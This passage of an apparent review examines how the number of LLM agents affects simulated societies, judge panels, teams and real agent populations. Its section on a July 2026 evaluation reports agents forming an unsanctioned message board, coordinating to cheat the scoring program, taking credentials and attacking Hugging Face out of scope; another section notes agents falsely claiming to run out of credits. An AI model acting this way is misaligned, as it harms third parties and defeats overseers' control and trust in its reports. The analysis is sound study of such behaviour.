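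This mechanism probably played little part in the Minecraft villages, because GPT-4o inferred roles from agents' plans. An agent could count as a guard even if nobody needed guarding. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a better setting for testing whether specialists disappear when they have too few customers. In it, 100 agents sustain a closed economy for weeks, and the software tracks every transfer of money.

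Rare jobs can also appear in large populations by chance. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of becoming a mapmaker, a group of 30 has at least one mapmaker 26% of the time and a group of 300 has one 95% of the time. The number of different jobs would therefore rise with population size even if agents ignored each other. A fairer test would check whether one village of 300 has jobs that appear in none of ten separate villages of 30.

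What agents know about each other also matters. If each agent in a village of 300 still heard about only 29 others, the village might behave like ten separate villages of 30, with ten times as many farmers but no new kinds of job.

### Taxes and votes

The tax experiments in *Project Sid* had 25 citizens, three influencers who argued for or against taxes, and an election manager. Every two minutes, the software prompted agents to put part of their belongings into a community chest. The law set the rate at 20%, and citizens initially paid about that much.

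After five minutes, citizens and influencers gave their opinions on the law. The election manager turned these into a few amendments, citizens voted, and the new law took effect at the ten-minute mark. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote lowered the rate to 5–10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%.

| Version of the experiment | Payments after the vote, anti-tax influencers | Payments after the vote, pro-tax influencers |
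|---|---|---|
| Law could change | Fell | Rose |
| Law stayed the same whatever the vote | No change | No change |
| Law could change, simplified agents | Rose | Rose |

The second version shows that influencers affected payments by changing the law, not by persuading citizens to disobey it. The simplified agents lacked several modules, including those for goals and social awareness, so it is unclear which mattered.

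Altera argues that large societies need laws because one-to-one communication becomes slow and unreliable as they grow. The experiment did not test this, but its design suggests which parts would depend on the number of agents. The software delivered the law to every citizen, so obeying it should work much the same among 1,000 agents. But the three influencers had to talk to citizens. If each held ten conversations before the agents gave their opinions, together they could reach each of 25 citizens about once, but at most 30 of 1,000. A single election manager would also have to condense 1,000 opinions into a few amendments, and could easily overlook a minority view.

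### Memes and a religion among 500 agents

The run with 500 agents lasted two and a half hours. About 200 agents started in six towns and the rest in the countryside between them. The agents had random personalities, except for 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook who wanted to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster.

Altera used a language model to identify recurring topics, which it calls memes. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed the environment, while those in Clearwater preferred pranks. Rural agents produced fewer memes per head than town agents, and *Project Sid* concludes that memes need a certain population density to spread. The result suggests that density matters, but comparing two densities in a single run cannot establish a threshold. Two of the listed memes came from the priests' religion, and another, a fixation on crafting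 oak logs, was an error.

Density can affect whether a belief survives because it determines how many other agents a believer meets. Each town had 33 agents within a radius of 50 blocks, which made it about 16 times as dense as the countryside at the start. Suppose that believers meet 16 new agents an hour in town and one in the countryside, convince 5% of them and lose interest after two hours. A believer in town then creates 16 × 0.05 × 2 = 1.6 new believers, while one in the countryside creates 0.1, so the belief can grow in town but fades in the countryside. Doubling both the population and the area of the map would leave these numbers unchanged.

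As with infections, population size matters more for how long an established belief lasts. The belief's expected duration includes a factor that grows exponentially with population. With R = 1.6, that factor is 23 for a town of 33 agents and about 180 million for a town of 200.

The Pastafarian experiment could not show this kind of survival or extinction. Altera counted agents as direct converts once they had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts if they had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent's status could not be downgraded, so the total could only rise. Even an agent that mocked the religion by name would count as a convert. The priests also kept their faith throughout, so the religion could not die out. After two hours, the number of converts was still rising, and traveling priests and converts had spread the religion to other towns.

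Towns can develop different cultures if residents mostly talk to others in their own town. That depends on how often agents travel between towns, and many of them did. Distance alone did not keep them apart, since the coordinates place Meadowbrook 200 to 300 blocks from its two nearest neighbors, about a minute's walk for a Minecraft character.

The towns may also have differed from the start. If 10% of agents have personalities that draw them to environmental topics, a town of 33 has about three such agents on average, but one town could easily have six and another only one. In towns of 3,300, the share would nearly always be between 9% and 11%. Larger towns should therefore start out more alike, so lasting differences between them would be better evidence that interaction had produced separate cultures.

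### Small worlds and different models

*Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Park and colleagues and an important predecessor of Project Sid, followed 25 agents in a simulated town for about two simulated days. The agents recorded their experiences, rated the importance of each one and periodically drew conclusions from them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), the agents developed daily routines and gossiped, and some were stubborn or deceptive. Agents in small worlds have also created institutions. In Artificial Leviathan, a simulation described in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), agents began in anarchy and eventually agreed to give an authority the power to enforce rules.

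*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept the population at ten agents and varied the language model. It ran five worlds for 15 days each, with the same rules, starting resources and preassigned roles. Agents could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The table shows one representative run per world. Repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, although the exact numbers differed.

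| Model | Survivors | Crimes (assault, theft, arson) | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose rapidly until all had died | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237, mostly early | 15 |

Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the Grok agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. The Claude agents committed no crimes but falsely claimed at least 18 times to have run out of credits, more than in any other world. These differences cannot be due to the number of agents, because every world started with ten.

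The mixture of models also changed how agents behaved. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when all ten agents ran on Grok, but in only 0.4% when three Grok agents shared a world with agents running on other models. With so few agents, one or two can strongly affect the totals. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed world.

The effect of a voting rule can also depend on the number of agents. A proposal in Emergence World needed support from 70% of voters. Seven out of ten agents were enough at first, but the three survivors of the mixed world had to be unanimous, since two out of three is only 67%. The table shows how often a proposal would pass if all agents voted independently.

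| Chance that an agent votes yes | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 38% | 2% |
| 80% | 51% | 88% | 99% |

In a large population, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether average support is above or below 70%, but in a small one the same rule can block popular proposals and pass unpopular ones. The survivors tried to add a fourth member, partly to make their group more resilient, but the new agent never appeared.

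### Why these worlds cannot be compared by size

The differences between the results of Emergence World with 10 agents, Generative Agents with 25 and Project Sid with 500 may not be effects of scale, because the studies also used different models, maps, memory systems and durations. The agents in Emergence World had assigned roles and 15 days to create institutions, whereas those in the Minecraft villages chose their own roles within 20 minutes.

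Even studies that use the same town can differ in ways that affect how often agents meet. *Infected Smallville* (2025) adapted the town from *Generative Agents* to study reactions to disease. It used a newer model and a new rule for starting conversations, which could change how quickly news spreads even with the same number of agents.

Much larger game worlds exist, but their size alone does not show which behaviors depend on scale. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public simulation with tens of thousands of agents, in which better-educated agents tended to be wealthier (rank correlation 0.65). Access to jobs depended on education, housing and competition with other agents. Adding agents could therefore make good jobs scarcer if the number of jobs stayed fixed, but not if it grew with the population. The controlled experiments varied the agents' design and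 kept the population at 80 agents per version, so they did not test the effect of population size.

In some worlds, population size depends on the agents' behavior. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents reproduce and die, and the texts they leave behind can influence later generations. Its runs produced division of labor and attempts at government, and differences between runs could be traced to particular inventions and forms of organization. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), a population with plentiful resources grew exponentially, though cost limited the experiment to one cheap model. If a larger population in such a world has more institutions, the cause may be its size, or it may be the plentiful food or successful cooperation that allowed it to grow.

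Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, consider the Generative Agents simulation too small for truly complex social behavior and include a large population in their definition of an agent society. They give no minimum size, and a definition cannot show what effect adding agents has. However, they also call for simulations in which researchers can adjust one property at a time.

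It is hard to change only the population size in a game world. Doubling the number of agents on the same map also doubles the density and halves the resources per agent. Doubling the size of the map as well keeps both the same but increases the distances between agents. Researchers would need to run both versions several times each to separate the effects of population, density and distance.

Simpler settings avoid the problem of space, but Muralidharan and colleagues ran their public goods experiments with at most 20 agents, too few to show whether a rare job or belief would survive. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* compared trust games across a wider range of population sizes and found that average trust stabilized as the population grew. Chance fluctuations in an average shrink as a population grows, so trust could have stabilized without any change in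 the agents' behavior.

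## Pooling judgements and dividing work among many agents

The average of many agents' answers varies less than a single answer, so asking many agents the same question should give a more reliable result. Suppose that each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and that the agents err independently. A majority vote among 11 agents is then right 75% of the time, a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time, and a vote among 1,001 is almost never wrong.

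Judges built on the same model do not err independently, because a question that misleads one copy tends to mislead the others. Suppose that 70% of questions are easy for a model and 30% are hard, and that each copy is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, or 62% overall. A majority vote among a very large number of copies is then right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one, so its accuracy is 70%, and adding more copies cannot raise it.

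### The effective number of judges

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short derivation of what this correlation costs. If each judge is right with probability p, a single vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The average of N votes then has a variance of

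p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. The N correlated judges are therefore worth

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 10 judges are worth about 5, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. No number of judges is worth more than 10, because N_eff approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is 0.32, so the ceiling is about three independent judges. Three such judges, each with an accuracy of 62%, would reach 68% by majority vote, close to the large group's 70%. The match is approximate because the formula describes the variance of the vote, and votes with the same variance can differ somewhat in accuracy.

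### Correlations between copies and between models

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labeling, used 21 judges that combined different models and prompts. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result with nine judges from seven model families.

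The correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. At these correlations, a panel of any size drawn from one family is worth at most 1.9 independent judges. With equal numbers from five families, the limit is about 2.6. Adding families therefore helps more than adding copies, but even an unlimited number of families would raise the limit only to 2.9.

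Some published figures overstate the problem because they count all agreement between judges, including agreement on correct answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five different models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages. The vote count would vary even if the models made independent errors, because some packages are relevant and others are not. *RoPoLL* (2026) similarly used correlations between the scores of 13 judges, and obtained ceilings of 1.4 to 2.0 independent evaluations, depending on the dataset.

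Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models from different companies. As models become more accurate, their errors may therefore become less independent.

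Results can differ widely from one pair of models to another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs on graduate-level science questions. Its measure, which also counts cases in which only one model is wrong, ranged from 47% for one pair to 2% for another.

Agreement between models also matters when nobody pools their judgments. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas random rankings would have left 0.3% without one. Part of this overlap is legitimate, since some applicants suit the job better than others, but adding employers gave rejected applicants far fewer new chances than the number of employers suggests.

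Most of the effect of pooling answers already appears in small groups. With a correlation of ρ = 0.36 between judges, five judges are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to 2.8. Agreement in a large population can therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is. A 60–40 split among 1,000 independent judges would almost never arise by chance, but it is very weak evidence if the 1,000 are equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

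### What discussion does to independence

Agents' answers can become more correlated when the agents see one another's answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before revising, the agents read their teammates' answers in one version, only their own in another, and answers to unrelated questions in a third.

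Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated a team's effective size from the spread of its final answers, so a team whose members all gave the same answer counted as a single agent. On arithmetic problems with free-form numerical answers, teams that read each other's answers leveled off at an effective size of 1.8. In the other two versions, teams of 30 reached about 6. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, debating teams leveled off at about 1.2. Teams that mixed three models leveled off higher, at 2.9 on the arithmetic problems and 1.8 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions.

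The difference between 1.8 and 6 mostly reflects a greater variety of wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, the effective size leveled off in every version. Debating teams and teams whose members reread their own answers were within 5 percentage points of each other in accuracy on all three tasks. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 26–28% for both kinds of team, so most of the improvement came from rereading answers, which a single agent can do.

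Their model of debate explains why a larger team does not stay more diverse. Suppose that an agent with a minority answer adopts the most common one with probability α each time it reads it. If most teammates already agree and the agent reads k of them in each of τ rounds, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a factor of about

(1 − α)^(kτ).

With α = 10%, reading one teammate in each of four rounds or four teammates in one round leaves about 66% of the disagreement. The formula does not include team size. Reading fewer teammates only delays the loss of diversity. Measured agreement was similar for equal values of kτ, though less so when agents had only one round.

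Agents' judgements can become even less independent when they choose one after another. In Wu and Xiao's simulations, simple rule-following agents each received a private signal that was right 60% of the time. When all of them voted on their own signals, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 75% with 11 agents to 100% in the largest populations, which had up to 100,000. In a second version, agents chose in turn and could see the running tally. Each agent followed its own signal unless one side led by at least two votes, and then it joined the leading side. Accuracy stayed near 69% at every population size, about the same as a majority vote among five independent agents.

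A short calculation reproduces this result. Take the signals in pairs. Both are right with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair decides. The right side therefore gets the decisive lead with probability

0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%.

On average, it takes 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9 pairs to reach a lead of two, after which every agent only copies earlier judgements. This accounts for the roughly four independent signals that Wu and Xiao measured.

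Accuracy recovered when agents sometimes used their own signals regardless of the tally, but they would have to do so often. If signals are right 60% of the time and a share x of newcomers ignores a large wrong majority, right votes outnumber wrong ones among newcomers only if 0.6x > 0.5, or x > 83%. Collecting all the answers before showing anyone the tally is simpler and works at any population size.

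### Teams that share a task

Agents can also divide a task instead of all answering the same question. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) connected more than a thousand agents in networks without loops, so work passed forward from agent to agent. Performance followed a logistic curve as the number of agents grew, and irregular networks did better than regular ones. If each added agent also revises the work once more, part of the gain could come from the extra computation.

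A year later, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving teams and single agents the same total computation budget. The comparison covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams in the main experiments had at most four agents. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the software joined their outputs without a vote. Centralized teams had a manager, decentralized teams discussed the task, and hybrid teams did both. The last two columns show the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

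| Task | Success of a single agent | Worst team structure | Best team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, averaged over all tasks and structures. The results for software repair and command-line work are rough because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

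Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while others study the news or the effects on operations, and a manager can combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a sequence of steps, and a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent did necessary work, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

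Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how many more tasks failed or how many agents adopted an error. Xie and colleagues measured the last of these in their five-agent teams. For failed tasks, Kim, Gu and colleagues give a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply 1.2 for independent teams and about 1.0 for the other three.

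The paper concludes that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Office tasks are a partial exception. The statistical support is limited because the 260 combinations come from only six sets of tasks, and the effect behind the conclusion was no longer significant after correcting for this. Within the narrow range of one to four agents, the number of agents had no significant effect on its own.

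### Costs that grow with the team

If a share s of a job has to happen step by step and N agents split the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N) = N/(1 + (N − 1)s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is the same formula as the effective number of judges, with s in place of ρ. If 10% of a job is sequential, 10 agents finish it about 5 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents finish it 9.9 times as fast. Extra agents don't speed up a fully sequential job.

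Coordination makes large teams slower than this limit suggests. Suppose that each agent adds a delay of 1% of the time a single agent would need, for example because a manager has to read its report. With s = 10%, nine agents finish in 29% of the single agent's time, which is close to the shortest possible, but ninety agents take as long as one. The best team size is inversely proportional to the square root of the delay per agent, so a manager that reads reports four times as fast can use only about twice as many agents.

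The structure of the group determines how fast coordination overhead grows. If every agent talks to every other, 10 agents have 45 channels and 1,000 have 499,500. A manager agent reduces this to one channel per worker but has to process all the reports. Agents that wait for each other can go only as fast as the slowest. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of getting stuck, a team of 10 has a 60% chance of finishing on time, and a team of 100 has less than a 1% chance.

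Conflicting edits also multiply as agents are added. If each agent edits one of 100 files at random each round, 10 agents produce about one conflict every two rounds, while 100 agents produce about 50 per round. The number of conflicts per agent stays roughly constant if the project grows with the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, at rates of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

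They also counted turns, each consisting of some reasoning and a response. Single agents needed 7 turns on average and hybrid teams 44. With the budget fixed at about 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process), that leaves about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent but only 110 for a hybrid team. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

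which predicts 157 turns for 10 agents. The fit is a poor guide to larger teams because it mixes the effects of size and structure. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11 turns and decentralized ones 26.

A few runs went up to nine agents. Teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the gains for centralized Gemini 2.5 Pro teams shrank beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar size for web development, where token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Total token use still rose as agents joined, and beyond eight, each new agent increased the total by more than the average agent already used.

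These optimal sizes apply to a team working on one job, and a population can contain many such teams. If 1,000 agents form 125 separate teams of eight, each with its own job and files, the coordination overhead per agent is the same as in a single team of eight. The overhead depends on population size only when teams share something, such as a manager, a code repository or a queue for the same tool.

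## Large agent populations observed outside simulations

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how many agents took part and which agents could contact each other. Three populations from 2026 formed under less control. One was on a social platform open to any agent, one was in a cybersecurity test where supposedly isolated agents found each other, and one was in a village where each resident had an agent. They show how large numbers of agents behave under real conditions, but nobody deliberately varied the number of agents.

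### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site modeled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote through a programming interface (API), while people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. The homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) listed more than 2.8 million, along with 1.5 million posts, or about one for every two accounts, and 12 million comments.

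Many Moltbook accounts never post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analyzed the site's first three and a half days and found 6,159 agents that had posted or commented, far fewer than the site said had registered. A small minority of these agents produced most of the content. The Gini coefficient of activity was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means all agents contribute equally and 1 means a single agent contributes everything. Agents created 4,532 communities, but only 486 contained a post.

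Replies were just as uneven. The average agent replied to 11.7 others, but the median was one, so a few very active agents wrote to a large part of the population. Replies received were spread more evenly. The average was the same, but the median agent received replies from six others. Holtz mapped the network of replies because the API shows how many followers an account has but not who they are. Votes were even more concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

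Holtz also compared the reply network with human ones.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reply links that went both ways | 20% | 30–70% of links on some social networks |
| Deepest comment thread | 5 levels | Often 10 or more on Reddit |
| Average steps between two members | 2.9 | Slightly more on Facebook in the early 2010s |

The first row probably exaggerates the difference. More than half of the posts appeared on January 30, the day before Holtz collected the data, which left many agents little time to answer those that had replied to them. The last row is weak evidence about social behavior. In a random network, the average distance is about ln N/ln k, where N is the number of members and k is the average number of links per member. For 5,981 agents with an average of 21 links, this gives 2.9, the same as the measured value. Facebook's distances were short for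 a much larger network, one with hundreds of millions of members.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes such comparisons as not very useful because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. Its sample from May had fewer than two comments per post, compared with about eight in Holtz's data. However, API access limits reduced the sample from a planned 10,000 posts to 3,050, so the difference may not reflect a change on the site.

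Shallow threads are the clearest difference from human discussions. Almost 95% of posts received a comment, half of them within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. The average comment received 0.07 replies, a rate analogous to the reproduction number of an infection. If this rate is the same at every level of a thread, the average comment depth should be 1/(1 − 0.07), or 1.08. Holtz measured 1.07. About 107,000 comments responded directly to a post, so two or three comments should have reached the fifth level (107,000 × 0.07⁴ ≈ 2.6) and probably none the sixth, which matches the observed maximum of five.

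The same calculation suggests that with ten times as many comments, the deepest thread would gain less than one level. A larger Moltbook would therefore have more short exchanges but hardly any long conversations, unless agents became more likely to answer comments.

#### Influence between agents and control by people

Researchers can't easily tell from such data how much the agents influenced one another. About 34% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates, some of them advertising a cryptocurrency, accounted for 16% of all messages. Agents may have copied these texts from each other, but one operator running many accounts could also have produced them. The remaining messages had few words in common, so there is little evidence that agents adapted each other's wording. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* also cites a study by Manik in which 18.4% of posts contained language urging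 others to act, but that figure counts attempts at influence whether or not they succeeded. To measure influence, researchers would have to know what each agent had read before it wrote.

It is uncertain how much of the activity on Moltbook people directed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop. But according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, agents register with an API key, and linking an account to a human operator is optional. A key does not prove that a model wrote a post, and an operator can tell an agent what to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an article that calls Moltbook a network "Any Human Can Control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of network analyses.

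People certainly influenced when the agents arrived. The number of posts rose from about 400 on January 29 to 7,400 the next day, when the site attracted wide public attention. Agents created 98% of the communities that day as well.

Nobody ran a smaller copy of Moltbook for comparison, so the closest substitute is the site's own growth. It had 8.3 comments per post when there were about 14,000 posts, and 8.0 when there were 1.5 million. The ratio barely changed, although changes in the mix of agents and spam may have offset each other. Thousands of active agents on Moltbook produced concentrated attention and shallow threads, but the evidence doesn't establish that their number was the cause.

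### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, which became an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the incident.

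#### How participation spread

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had written on the board, and after six hours 76 had. That is far fewer than an infection would normally have reached after growing from one carrier to 53 in three hours, since most of the population had not yet taken part. The number of participants rose sharply only when OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11. Agents had to find the board by exploring the shared service, so its growth depended on how many of them did so. Participants ultimately made up at most about 6% of the population, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

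Whether an agent went looking depended largely on its task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

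The attack spread much faster than the board had. It grew out of a joint effort to find a way to cheat on the tasks. On the morning of July 11, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The agents already had a common channel and a common aim, so one piece of news could redirect hundreds of them.

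#### The agents' reasons

METR used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the tasks, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
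| Exploring opportunities as they arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the task required them to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with a problem they all had, and fewer joined because another agent had asked them to. There was also some herding. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

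The near-unanimity is less surprising because about 95% of the participants ran on the same internal research model. Their decisions were therefore probably far from independent, like the votes of judges that share a model. The lack of objections also suggests this. Many agents noted that the attack was out of scope, and at least one refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried, so a large population of similar agents does not reliably include a whistleblower. If each of roughly 1,300 agents had independently had a 1% chance of trying, about 13 would have done so.

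#### Coordination and crowding

A few agents organized much of the work. One with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The eleven agents METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early July 12, along with many others. Activity then dropped, but because so many agents stopped at once, the drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

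Some agents also risked or ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. Only a group can benefit from this, because an agent that has stopped cannot use what it learned. Two agents would be enough in principle, but a larger group is more likely to include some with little budget left and so little to lose.

The clearest effect of size was crowding. The board began as a single list of messages, which soon became too long to read easily. On July 9, one agent created a separate mailbox for its own messages, explaining that the list had grown too large, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and agents working on the same task began using its mailbox. Others then copied the arrangement. Between July 6 and 13, METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes. Agents also began signing important messages cryptographically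 after one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents did this, sending 429 signed messages in total.

Ten agents would have had much less trouble with crowding, so the need for mailboxes plausibly depended on the number of messages. Other features of the board probably did not require a large population. OpenAI traces leaving messages on shared services to training, where models learned to cooperate through an official tool and, in rare cases, improvised their own channels. Its agents had already formed such a board in May, when one left a note asking for a missing file and others found it.

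#### Would a smaller test have produced a board?

The number of agents probably affected whether any of them started a board. During the July test, agents started a less popular board about five hours before the main one. If two agents out of 20,000 had each started a board independently, the rate would be one in 10,000, and a test with 100 agents would produce a board about 1% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because agents that found an existing board had no reason to start their own.

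There was no smaller run for comparison. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they do not show how the isolated agents behaved. OpenAI's follow-up experiments changed the instructions and the surrounding software but not the population size. Using the setup from OpenAI's products could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident therefore shows that 1,200 agents can organize themselves and that most of them will join an attack under these conditions, but not that 100 agents with the same tasks, budgets and shared service would have behaved differently.

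### The agent village in California

Edge Esmeralda is a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where people interested in technology, science and art live together for up to four weeks. The event ran from May 30 to June 27, and the organizers expected over 500 people, with about 150 present at a time (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). Residents could claim a personal agent that answered questions, booked events and looked for people they might want to meet. The organizers' own account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, reports 239 agents. Residents sent them 4,866 recorded messages, or about 20 per agent.

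The agents also negotiated introductions with one another. Residents had told them about 505 wishes, such as finding a cofounder or giving away a dog. From these, the matching service identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them (about 6%) to the people involved. Residents accepted 147 of the suggestions (26%) by starting a chat. The figures come from Index Network, the company that built the service.

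Human attention limited the process more than the agents' speed did. For accepted connections, the agents typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, but it typically took 20 hours after a match was found for both people to agree. Some residents received more suggestions than they could handle. One organizer noted that schedules were too full in the first week, and after one talk four or five people wrote to him asking to meet.

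This problem should grow with the population. The 9,688 possible connections amount to about 81 per agent. If the same share of pairs matched in a population ten times as large, each agent would find about 810 connections, but its owner would have no more time to meet people. To keep the number of suggestions per person the same, the service would have to reject 99.4% of possible connections instead of 94%.

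Shared resources caused other problems. The setup system failed when dozens of residents tried to create agents at the same time, and agents used up their shared credits. The organizers believe agents that each serve their own user well can still cause trouble for the village as a whole. But some of the errors that occurred, such as agents inventing personal details about their users, could have happened just as easily with a single agent.

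Residents also built institutions for the agents. On one forum, agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution. In a separate project, residents created 82 AI personas to help decide how to spend a community fund. The participating personas judged 35 proposals independently, and a program combined their judgements into ten grant rounds of $1,000 each. The residents the personas represented did not confirm the final allocation.

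The organizers' figures cover a single village with 239 agents and include no smaller group for comparison, so they don't show that the number of agents caused the results. They also don't show how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway, since residents shared meals and talks. Randomly dividing the residents into one matching network of about 180 agents and three of about 20 each would have allowed a comparison by size, because all four groups would have lived in the same place and attended the same events.

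## Scale effects produced by the experiment itself

Nobody varied the number of agents on Moltbook or in the Hugging Face incident. Researchers can vary it in simulations, but adding agents often changes other parts of the experiment too, such as prompt length or the number of turns each agent gets. The outcome can then change with the population size, N, even if no social mechanism depends on N. Wu and Xiao wrote a checklist of such errors, which they go through before predicting how a mechanism will behave in a larger population.

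### Run length and activity

A fixed run length can make a slow population look like one that cannot agree. Tanaka's naming agents need about as many rounds to settle on a word as there are agents in the population. If every run stops after 200 rounds, most populations of 50 agents will have agreed and hardly any populations of 1,000 will, although the larger ones would have agreed later. Running the large populations for longer shows whether they were merely slow.

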